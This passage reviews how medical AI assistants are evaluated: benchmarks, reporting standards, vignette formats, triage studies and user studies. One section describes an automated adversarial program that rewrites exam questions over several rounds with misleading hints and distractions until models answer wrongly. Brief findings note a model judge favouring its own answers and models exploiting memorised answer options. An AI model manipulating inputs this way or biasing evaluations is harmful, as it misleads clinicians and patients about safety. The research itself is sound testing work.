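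Three days after publication, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 doctors to compare pairs of answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence's users. The researchers calculated each system's win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, this was +25 points for OpenEvidence, −2 for both Claude and Gemini, and −21 for GPT-5.5.

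This study has the opposite weakness to the first, because its questions came from people who had chosen OpenEvidence. The company also ran the survey and paid the doctors, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed the evaluation. Doctors took a median of about two minutes to compare a pair of answers, which is enough time to form a preference but hardly enough to check a difficult answer against the literature.

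The most informative result comes from the 187 HealthBench questions that Feng and colleagues included. Doctors preferred OpenEvidence's answers on those too, with a win difference of 14 points for accuracy. In the NYU study, AI judges had put OpenEvidence far behind the general models on the same benchmark. The two studies used different model versions and may have used different questions, but the different marking methods could easily explain much of the reversal.

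Feng and colleagues also had three language models judge the same pairs as the doctors. They measured how well the models' rankings agreed with the doctors' on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Gemini averaged 0.47, Claude 0.27 and GPT-5.5 −0.20. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three models gave −0.07, so using several judges did not prevent poor agreement with the doctors. But with only four systems to rank, swapping one pair changes the figure by about 0.33, and the models generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best.

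Both studies therefore show which answers some doctors preferred for some kinds of questions, but neither followed patients to find out whether those answers were right.

### What the standards require

Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, extended the STARD rules to AI. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has 40 numbered items, several of which help a reader find the faults described here:

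| Possible fault | What researchers must report |
|---|---|
| Verification bias | A diagram of what happened to all participants, and how the researchers handled missing results |
| Differential verification | The reference standard in enough detail to repeat it, and any delay or treatment between the test and the reference standard |
| Incorporation bias | Whether the people who applied the reference standard could see the test's results |
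| Imperfect reference standard | Why the researchers chose that standard, and who labelled the data, with their experience |
| Selection of clear cases | How the researchers handled results that were neither positive nor negative |

The last item would matter for a comparison like NYU's, because UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the doctors' questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. If every refusal received the lowest mark, the answers UpToDate gave averaged about 3.68, roughly level with Gemini's. Refusing may be the safest response to some questions and dangerous for others, so a single average is hard to interpret without this information.

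STARD-AI specifies what researchers should disclose, but a study can follow it perfectly and still be badly biased. People who review studies of diagnostic tests use a tool called QUADAS to judge that bias. Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published its third version, *QUADAS-3*, in February 2026. A 2024 protocol, *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI*, describes plans for a separate version for AI.

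According to the University of Bristol, reviewers using QUADAS-3 begin by defining the ideal trial for their question. They then look for bias in four areas: the participants, the test, the way researchers established the target condition, and the analysis. For a triage assistant, the ideal might be a trial in which a doctor promptly examines every user without seeing the assistant's advice.

Reviewers now judge each estimate separately, rather than the study as a whole, as they did in the previous version. This suits the triage example, because the same 1,896 checked users yield badly biased figures for sensitivity and specificity but correct predictive values. Both standards are for studies of diagnostic accuracy, so they largely don't apply to a benchmark of free-text answers such as HealthBench. A reader can still ask its developers the questions in the table.

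## Compare the written case with a real consultation

Even when a benchmark has the right mix of patients and the right answers, the way it presents each case can change an assistant's score. Unlike a real user, an exam gives the assistant a write-up of a completed patient interview, and often a short list of answers it must choose from.

### What a vignette supplies

Researchers often test symptom checkers, apps that ask about symptoms and recommend a level of care, on vignettes. A vignette is a short written description of a patient, composed for testing or teaching. Many studies use a set of 45 that Hannah Semigran and colleagues published in 2015. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, reprint one about a 30-year-old man with a painful, swollen right eye. A real man with the same eye might write something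 quite different:

| What the vignette supplies | In the vignette | What a real user might write |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts, already selected | No injury, no crusting, no change in vision, no new soaps or creams | "My eye is swollen and it hurts" |
| Clinical wording | "localized tenderness to palpation and erythema" | "It's red and sore if I touch it" |
| Examination and measurements | The eyeball and everything else are normal | Nothing |
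| One problem at a time | The eye | The eye, a headache since Monday and a question about blood-pressure tablets |

The list of things the man does not have is especially helpful, because a change in vision would have suggested something worse than a stye. A doctor would get that information by asking.

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 30 scenarios to test ChatGPT Health, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs or laboratory values. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), they report that the added findings raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy rose from 34.4% to 95.3% for patients who could safely stay at home, but showed no clear change for emergencies. A benchmark that always includes test results could therefore badly underestimate how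 often an assistant sends people to a doctor unnecessarily.

### Vignettes and patients' own words

*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* warns that vignette studies may overestimate accuracy because test users enter the facts in a more orderly way than patients would. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, physicians entered the cases, and the paper acknowledges that they may understand the terms better than patients and fill in missing details correctly.

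Kopka and colleagues tested the effect of the vignettes themselves. They collected two weeks of posts from June 2023 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions. They drew posts at random until they had 45 with roughly the mix of complaints that people enter into symptom checkers. They corrected typing errors and standardised units but otherwise left the text unchanged. Two physicians then agreed on how urgent each case was.

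Members of the public, symptom checkers and language models all did better on these posts than on Semigran's vignettes. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 to 2.0 times as high, and the odds of a safe one were 1.8 to 3.4 times as high. For example, if 60% of answers were correct on Semigran's vignettes, about 70% to 75% would be correct on the posts. Errors on the posts were also more often over-triage, and the ranking of the best apps and models changed.

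This result is the opposite of what critics of vignettes expected, but the posts may have been easier for other reasons. Only two of the 45 described emergencies, so there were few chances to give a dangerous answer. Kopka and colleagues also excluded posts with too little detail to judge and posts of more than 1,000 characters, which removed the least informative and most rambling patients. The physicians who set the right answers saw only the post. If someone with a heart attack forgot to mention the chest pain, the physicians might have called the case minor, and an assistant that agreed would have been marked correct.

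Other evidence supports the critics. According to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026), the best models score about 92 on medical exams but only 44.8% on BRIDGE, a benchmark built from health records, case reports and consultations. BRIDGE differs from the exams in its tasks as well as its text, so the gap doesn't show how much harder real clinical writing is to understand.

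### Which vignettes can tell assistants apart

Test theory, the statistics behind school and university exams, can be used to check individual vignettes. Kopka and Feufel (2024) use two of its measures in *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*. Item difficulty is based on how many test-takers solve a case, and a value of zero means nobody does. The item-total correlation shows whether those who solve a case also tend to solve other cases of the same urgency. If strong assistants fail a case and weak ones pass it, the correlation is negative, and the case may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

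Kopka and Feufel had already found that Semigran's vignettes did poorly on such measures. When they applied the same measures to the 45 Reddit posts, six posts had a negative correlation for members of the public, and six did for symptom checkers. The posts worked much less well for language models. All five models failed nine of the cases, another seven cases had a negative correlation, and only six had a positive one. The correlation could not be calculated for the rest. So only about six of the 45 cases could reliably separate a better model from a worse one, though the number would probably be higher with more than five models.

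The usual remedy is to drop the cases that fail these checks. That makes sense for ranking products, since a case that every assistant gets wrong doesn't help anyone choose between them. But it could hide a safety problem, because such cases are important for estimating how much harm the assistants all do. For example, the models rarely solved the self-care cases, which suggests that they sent nearly everyone to a doctor.

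The checks also can't show that a set of vignettes resembles real consultations. If every vignette rewarded familiarity with clinical prose, the results would still be highly consistent.

### How a question can give away its answer

In the MedQA question about the man back from Cancun, a test-taker who can't name the infection from the description can still rule out tuberculosis and lupus and guess between the other two options. In a real consultation, there is no list of four diagnoses that is certain to include the right one.

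The question may also have been in a model's training data, because MedQA has been public since 2020. A model that had memorised 30% of the questions and could answer 85% of the others would score 89.5%, but it would lose the extra 4.5 points with new patients.

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research looked for such shortcuts in questions that come with a medical image, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash. They first removed the images. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. The written description is often enough for a diagnosis, so the model was not necessarily relying on a shortcut, but a high score on the *JAMA* questions is poor evidence that a model can read images.

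The researchers then selected 175 *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many simply asked for the diagnosis. Guessing among five options should score 20%, but GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the images. If it got a share k of the questions right through something other than the image or luck, and guessed the rest, then k + 0.2 × (1 − k) = 0.377, which makes k about 22%.

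To find out where those answers came from, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions. The right answer was still on the list, but GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, the same as guessing. The original wrong options must therefore have helped it. GPT-5 may have memorized that set of options, or it may have learned which of several similar diagnoses exam writers usually make the correct one, but the experiment doesn't show which.

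With the image present, the same change raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%, because unrelated options are easy to rule out. Nearly 25 points therefore depended on how plausible the wrong answers were. Shuffling the options had smaller effects: GPT-5 got ten fewer of the 175 questions right without the image and eight more with it, which could largely be chance.

In another test, the researchers replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched an originally wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Some of the new images may have been harder to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge, so memorised pairs of images and answers may not explain the whole fall.

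The older GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images, the lowest of the leading models, because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is the right response when a patient asks about a rash but forgets to attach the photograph.

These results first circulated as a preprint. In June, Topol (2026) announced that *Nature Medicine* had published a study of this kind that also covered Claude 3.5.

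### Searching for failures

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, went further and built software that tries to make a model fail. They began with 16 models, whose median score on MedQA was 86%. Adding one sentence that told the models more than one option could be correct lowered the median to 80%. Four models still scored above 90%, but three lost more than 35 points.

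For each model, the team then took 100 questions that model had answered correctly. An attacking program altered each question for up to five rounds, basing each new change on the model's last reply. Using six tools, it could, for example, reverse the question, add more wrong options, insert a distracting story, plant a misleading hint or include a physiologically impossible detail.

The median model eventually gave a wrong answer to 94% of the questions it had first answered correctly. The most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69%. The team also attacked the six best models on 192 open-ended HealthBench cases, where the program targeted a criterion the model had met, such as referring the patient to an emergency department. These attacks succeeded 76% of the time on average.

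These failure rates are easy to misread because they count a question as failed if any of several attacks succeeds. If each round of attack had an independent 43% chance of success, the assistant would fail within five rounds 94% of the time. For o4-mini, the corresponding chance is 21%. The real rounds weren't independent, because the program learned from each reply. Patients add irrelevant stories and mistaken beliefs, but they don't keep rewording a question until the assistant gets it wrong.

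The study is good evidence that a correct answer on MedQA can be fragile, and the attacks may help developers find faults before patients encounter them. But it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will get an unsafe answer, which would require measuring how often each kind of distraction occurs in real conversations.

### The ChatGPT Health study

The best-known dispute about test format began with the Mount Sinai study, in which Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch by OpenAI in January 2026. They used two versions of each of 30 scenarios and presented the resulting 60 vignettes under 16 conditions each, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether there was a barrier to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms.

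Each message ended with a template for the reply. ChatGPT Health had to give an explanation of at most 150 words, a confidence score and one letter:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The instructions also told it to use only the information in the message and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

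In February, Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) announced that the tool had under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. The announcement mentioned the 60 scenarios and 960 interactions, but not that only four vignettes had D as their single correct answer. Those four covered two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. After a reviewer questioned the small number, the researchers tested four more emergencies with typical symptoms:

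| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| **Original total** | **64** | **33 (52%)** |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 128 | 0 (0%) |
| **All six conditions** | **192** | **33 (17%)** |

The rate could be 52% or 17% depending on which emergencies the researchers included, and neither figure estimates how often the tool misses emergencies among its users. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 63% if the original 64 responses were independent, but they came from 16 versions of each of four vignettes, and a reviewer pointed out that the variations mostly did not change the triage results. The study therefore provides very little evidence about emergencies in general, although it provides a lot about one asthma attack.

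Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is progressing. In the asthma case, its explanation described a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Their suggestion fits the usual pattern in diagnostic tests, which miss early disease more often than fully developed disease, but two conditions are too few to establish it.

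The reviewers also objected to the format. One recommended letting the model answer freely and then sorting its replies into the four levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the letters because they make results reproducible, and said they had not tried other wordings. They argued that the vignettes were, if anything, too easy. They reasoned that if the tool missed half of emergencies when the information was clear and complete, it was "unlikely to be superior" with the incomplete messages that real users send.

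That argument is reasonable for the wording of the cases, although the Reddit posts show that real descriptions don't always lower the score. It doesn't apply to the ban on questions, because a real user who gives incomplete information can supply the rest when the assistant asks.

The objections about letters probably don't affect what may be the study's most worrying result. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user may be at risk of suicide. The banner appeared in only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and it appeared more reliably when the patient had not identified a method than when they had. The platform shows this banner separately from the model's reply, so forcing the model to choose a letter can't easily explain its absence.

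The comparison between conditions is also more reliable than the headline rate, because both conditions used the same format. In cases where two neighbouring levels of care were acceptable, the recommendation shifted from its baseline in 3.3% of responses without the friend's or relative's reassurance and in 13.3% with it. About half of all shifts were towards less urgent care.

### OpenAI's reply

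In a post on X that Kucharski quotes, a member of OpenAI's health team criticised the researchers for demanding a multiple-choice answer after one message and preventing follow-up questions. The team member also noted that about 85% of the missed emergencies came from a single scenario. When OpenAI reran the published cases and let the model respond naturally, it asked for more context in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases.

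The count of scenarios is correct, and the complaint about follow-up questions is fair. But the 80% figure shows only that the model asked something. In the quoted post, OpenAI doesn't report what the model advised once it had an answer, or what it told the other patients. A question can also delay care if the user is already struggling to breathe. OpenAI would need to report the final advice to support a claim of safety.

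### The Macquarie replication

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of the format directly. The researchers, at Macquarie University in Sydney, used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia.

They began with 17 scenarios of their own. For an asthma attack, they kept the facts the same and changed only the form of the reply, with 25 trials of each:

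| Model | Recommended emergency care by letter | Recommended emergency care in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 (16%) | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 (24%) | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 (0%) | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

All five of these models gave the right advice every time in free text. Anyone who saw only the letters would conclude that three were dangerous for people with asthma and two were safe.

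The first version of the paper covered only this set of scenarios. The models did 6.4 points better with natural messages than with the exam template, and the team concluded that the format caused the failures. They then tested six models on Mount Sinai's 60 original vignettes and had to narrow that conclusion.

This time they varied the wording of the case and the form of the reply separately. A language model rewrote each vignette as a patient's message without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the results. Two other models sorted the free-text replies into the four levels:

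| Wording of the case | Form of the reply | Accuracy, 60 vignettes | Under-triage, 4 emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Full exam template | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's message | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free text now scored slightly lower than the exact prompt and tripled the rate of under-triage. Asking for a single letter raised accuracy on the patients' messages by 5.7 points. The effect reversed even for asthma. Free text had raised three models to a perfect score on the team's own asthma case, but on Mount Sinai's version without measurements, the models recommended emergency care in 4 of 12 replies with the template and in none of the free-text replies.

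Fraile Navarro and colleagues read the free-text replies behind these misses and found that every one advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or sooner. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically said that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The judges had been told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often marked this as C. When the models had to choose a letter for the same message, they chose D every time.

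Conditional advice of this kind was common. In 60% of 720 free-text replies, the advice on whether to seek more urgent care depended on something the model didn't know, and 37% of replies asked the patient a direct question. A four-letter scale can't record an answer such as "D if your ketones are high, otherwise C".

Whether such a reply is safe depends on the reader. A diabetic patient who has test strips and uses them immediately could be on the way to hospital within minutes. Someone who notices only "be seen today" might book an appointment for the evening. The same reply gave the first patient good emergency advice and under-triaged the second, so the C is a crude but not absurd score.

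The right answers were also open to dispute. The Mount Sinai physicians agreed closely with one another, with a kappa of 0.90, but when the Macquarie physician reviewed 15 contested replies, he or she chose a level of care within Mount Sinai's accepted range for only six. The physician did not think emergency care was the only defensible advice for the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as safe. One physician's view of a small, deliberately difficult sample can't establish which answers were right, but it weakens the claim that 28 of the 33 original misses were clear errors.

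The replication doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe either. The team tested general models, which may behave differently from the finished product, and ran only one of the 16 conditions. ChatGPT Health had missed an emergency in one of the four matching responses, or 25%. The models also wrote a new reply for each format, so some of the differences may come from changes in the advice and not just from how it was scored.

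A further experiment shows how sensitive the scores are to instructions. The researchers asked the models to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs treatment. GPT-5.3 Instant's score rose from 74.2% with plain free text to 90.0% with this instruction, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 66.7%, reversing the order of the two models. This was a single run.

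### Format checks to report

Exam format can understate an assistant's safety as well as overstate it. Multiple-choice options can help a model find an answer it couldn't reach without them, but requiring it to answer with a single letter can hide good advice or cause a sensible question to be marked wrong. Whether the format overstates or understates safety depends on the model and the case, so benchmark developers have to measure the effect and publish it.

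Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend several of the checks below, including those on wording, reply format, marking and follow-up questions. The checks on options and missing images follow from the Microsoft tests.

| What to check | What to do and report |
|---|---|
| Wording | Present the same facts in clinical language and in a patient's words |
| Reply format | Score the same cases with fixed options and with free text |
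| Instructions | Remove the exam template without changing the case |
| Measurements | Give separate results for cases with and without test results |
| Answer options | Shuffle them, and replace the wrong ones with unrelated ones |
| Missing information | Remove an image or a fact that the answer requires, and count refusals separately from errors |
| Memorised questions | Include new, unpublished cases and compare the scores |
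| Marking | Report how often judges disagree, and whether errors are under-triage or over-triage |
| Follow-up questions | Let the assistant ask, and answer it before scoring its advice |
| Number of cases | Count distinct patients separately from variants and repeated runs |

Most of these take little work for a developer who already has the cases. The Macquarie team needed only 2,520 replies to compare four formats across six models. Writing new cases and having physicians check the patient-style messages take more work.

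Follow-up questions are harder to test because someone has to supply the patient's answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing them in advance. For the asthma case, the script might say that the inhaler helped for half an hour before the tightness came back. An assistant would receive this information only if it asked about the inhaler. Researchers could then score the final recommendation, so a useful question would improve the score only if it led to better advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important experiment still missing from the field, including from their own work. Scripted answers would still be clear and truthful, whereas real users may leave out a symptom even when the assistant asks about it.

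## Test the assistant with the people who will use it

Real users decide what to tell an assistant and how to interpret its reply. To measure both, researchers have to give people the assistant and record their decisions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., February 2026) reports a University of Oxford study that did this. *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026) calls it the largest user study yet of chatbots giving medical advice to the public.

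### The Oxford study

The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played the patient in up to two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly got a severe headache at the cinema. Others involved gallstones, pneumonia and a common cold. The participant chose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind that choice.

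Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best disposition for each. Four more doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. A participant who named at least one condition from the doctors' combined list counted as right.

The researchers assigned people at random to one of three language models or to a control group, which could use whatever it would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The team also put the scenarios directly to the models, without any user:

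| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | n/a |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | n/a |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | 47% |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | n/a |
| User chooses the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | about 43% |

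(The control group's 47% comes from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*.)

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the models were much less likely to name a relevant condition than the models alone. They also did worse than the control group, who didn't use the models and whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

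The groups didn't differ significantly on dispositions, the decisions about where to seek care, which matter more for safety. All of the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The study found neither benefit nor harm from the chatbots on these decisions, but it could have missed a small effect in either direction. With 600 responses per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between any two groups extends about 5.6 percentage points either way.

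### Where the right answers went

The first problem was that users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 of the opening messages gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Another deliberately held back a fact to test the model's suggestions. Because the sample is small, the true share of incomplete opening messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

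Two participants described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A sudden start is an important clue, so the difference in advice wasn't arbitrary. But a doctor who heard the shorter version would have asked how the headache began.

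The models also made mistakes of their own. One gave a user part of an American phone number and then recommended calling Australia's emergency line.

By the end of the conversation, the models had mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases on average. Users included only about half of these in their final lists. They had an average of 2.21 suggestions to choose from, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions they finally listed, 38.7% were right, which is only slightly better than choosing at random from the suggestions, so users were hardly able to tell the good ones from the bad. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two models, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions.

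These figures suggest that helping users keep the right suggestions would improve results more than helping them describe their cases. If users had described every case perfectly but still kept only half of the right suggestions, about 47% would have named a relevant condition, the same as the control group. If they had described the cases as badly as they did but kept every right suggestion, 69% would have named one.

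Part of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition listed in it matched. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to be right. The comparison with the control group is more reliable, because people in both groups answered the same question for the same pay.

For dispositions, however, the models alone were wrong 44% of the time and their users about 57%, so most of the users' errors would have remained even if no accuracy had been lost in conversation.

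### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Exam scores would have been a poor predictor of these results. Bean and colleagues picked out 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios and scored each model on them. The models usually passed, with the pass mark at about 60%. But in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Across scenarios, exam scores and users' results were largely uncorrelated.

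Some of that lack of correlation is due to noise. Only six of the questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned bleeding around the brain, so one lucky guess could move a score by 10 points or more. The size of the gap is harder to attribute to noise, because the exam score was higher than the users' score in all 30 combinations of model and scenario for naming conditions, and in 26 of 30 for dispositions.

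The team then replaced the participants with simulated patients. GPT-4o played a patient without medical knowledge, talked to each of the three models and answered the same two questions, ten times per scenario and model. The simulated patients chose the right disposition in 57.3% of conversations, almost exactly the rate the models achieved alone. They named a relevant condition in 60.7%, and this drop from the models' rate alone was a little over half as large as the drop with human participants.

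The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right disposition or none did. When they did 30 points better on one scenario than another, GPT-4o's real users did only about 10 points better. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated.

Better simulations may be possible. *VeriSim* (2026) adds noise to the way simulated patients communicate, and its human evaluators rated the conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism. But a conversation can look realistic without predicting how people will do. That requires running the same test with both, which researchers have done mainly outside medicine:

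- Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, gave simulated users a background and a writing style. Their ratings of assistants then agreed fairly well with people's, with a rank correlation of 0.7, on maths tutoring and writing documents.
- Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an assistant's success rate on shopping tasks changed by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. The simulation was least faithful for speakers of African American and Indian English.
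- *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. More capable models weren't necessarily better at imitating users, and the simulated users gave more positive feedback.

Developers can still use simulated patients to find faults early, since an assistant that misleads a cooperative simulated patient needs fixing anyway. But a good result in these tests is weak evidence of how the assistant will perform with the public, and it may be weakest for groups whose English differs from that of most training text.

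### Newer models and newer studies

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now obsolete. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had phased out the model in the study and that its current models were significantly better at answering health questions.

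That is a fair objection to using the 34.5% as an estimate for today's assistants. But the old models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had all the facts, so greater knowledge could raise that figure by at most five points. A large improvement would have to come from the conversation, for instance if the assistant asked about missing symptoms and made its main advice hard to overlook. Newer models sometimes ask, as in the Macquarie replication.

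The participants were also acting, so it isn't clear whether real patients would do better or worse. The participants received £2.25 each, and a wrong answer couldn't harm them. A person in real pain has more reason to read carefully and can check whether the pain gets worse after a meal, but may be frightened or confused. Real patients must also notice their own symptoms, without the plain written list of every relevant fact that participants were given.

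None of the 2026 studies repeats the Oxford comparison with current models, so nobody knows yet whether the gap has narrowed, and the closest evidence is mixed.

Google ran the largest of them. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) was offered to 5,960 American adults and compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an assistant designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated conversations with the designed assistants as more comprehensive than those with the chatbot and about as safe, and people who used these assistants more often felt prepared. But the study had no group without AI, and people who feel prepared may still choose the wrong care.

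In a smaller Google study, 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a diagnostic chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the preset safety grounds, although they corrected or added to as many as six. These results are encouraging for supervised use, but the study had no comparison group, and by the rule of three, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%.

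In the real conversations analyzed in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, the share of high-risk replies rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria. People weren't assigned to models at random, so they may have brought more serious questions to the newer ones. Even so, if better models had solved the problem, we would expect the share to have fallen.

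A trial registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* could help settle the question. It enrolled 6,360 people, compared AI help with ordinary internet search and finished in July 2025, but its results don't appear to be public yet.

### Whether people follow the advice

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. That is about 13% of all adults, so a chatbot's advice could change many decisions about whether to see a provider.

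In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people online, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 (48%) said they had followed the advice, and 12 had checked it against another source. People followed advice from search engines and health websites more often. With so few chatbot users in the survey, the true share who follow the advice could be between about 36% and 60%.

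We can't use this 48% as the value of *a* in the formula for expected harm, because many of the 30 people probably received good advice or would have done the same thing anyway.

Stated intentions are also a poor substitute for data on what people do. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* reports that Infermedica's public symptom checker recorded 116,890 consultations in 28 weeks of 2025, but the checker asked users only what they intended to do. A study in Portugal followed people further.

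### The Ada study in Portugal

Ada Health makes a symptom checker that CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network, built into its app. In *From Advice to Action*, Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026) asked 1,470 adults what care they planned to seek, once before they used the checker and again after they read its report. They then looked for visits in CUF's records over the next 14 days and emailed people with no recorded visit. Six of the eleven authors work for Ada and four for CUF. An Ada employee ran the statistical analysis, which CUF's statisticians audited independently.

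A third of users changed their plans straight after the assessment. But of the 659 people whose post-assessment plan and actual behaviour were both known, only 299 (45%) followed that plan.

The main result concerns 382 people who did not go to an emergency department. A panel of CUF physicians judged that 29.8% of them had planned the right level of care before using Ada, and that 64.4% eventually received it. Little of that improvement appeared in people's plans right after they read the advice. Among the 363 people whose plans were rated both before and after, the share with an appropriate plan rose only from 30.0% to 35.3%. The app then showed links to book a video consultation or same-day appointment, and these may have changed more minds than the advice did. Symptoms also change over two weeks. Cotte and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes without a control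 group.

They do argue that the assessment itself contributed, because people with an appropriate plan after it had 2.84 times the odds of ending up with appropriate care. But people who plan sensibly may do so with or without an app. In the same analysis, patients who got appropriate advice from Ada were not significantly more likely to act appropriately. If that holds elsewhere, the accuracy of the advice would be a weak guide to its effects.

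The evidence on emergencies is thinner. Of 96 people who had planned to go to an emergency department, 37 went elsewhere or stayed at home. Physicians could rate 29 of the 96 from a follow-up visit and thought 27 had been right to avoid the emergency department. Of the other two, one had pneumonia and one had a suspected broken wrist. Ada had told both to seek emergency care, but neither did. Overall, emergency visits rose from 96 planned to 152 made, although the paper's discussion describes a reduction.

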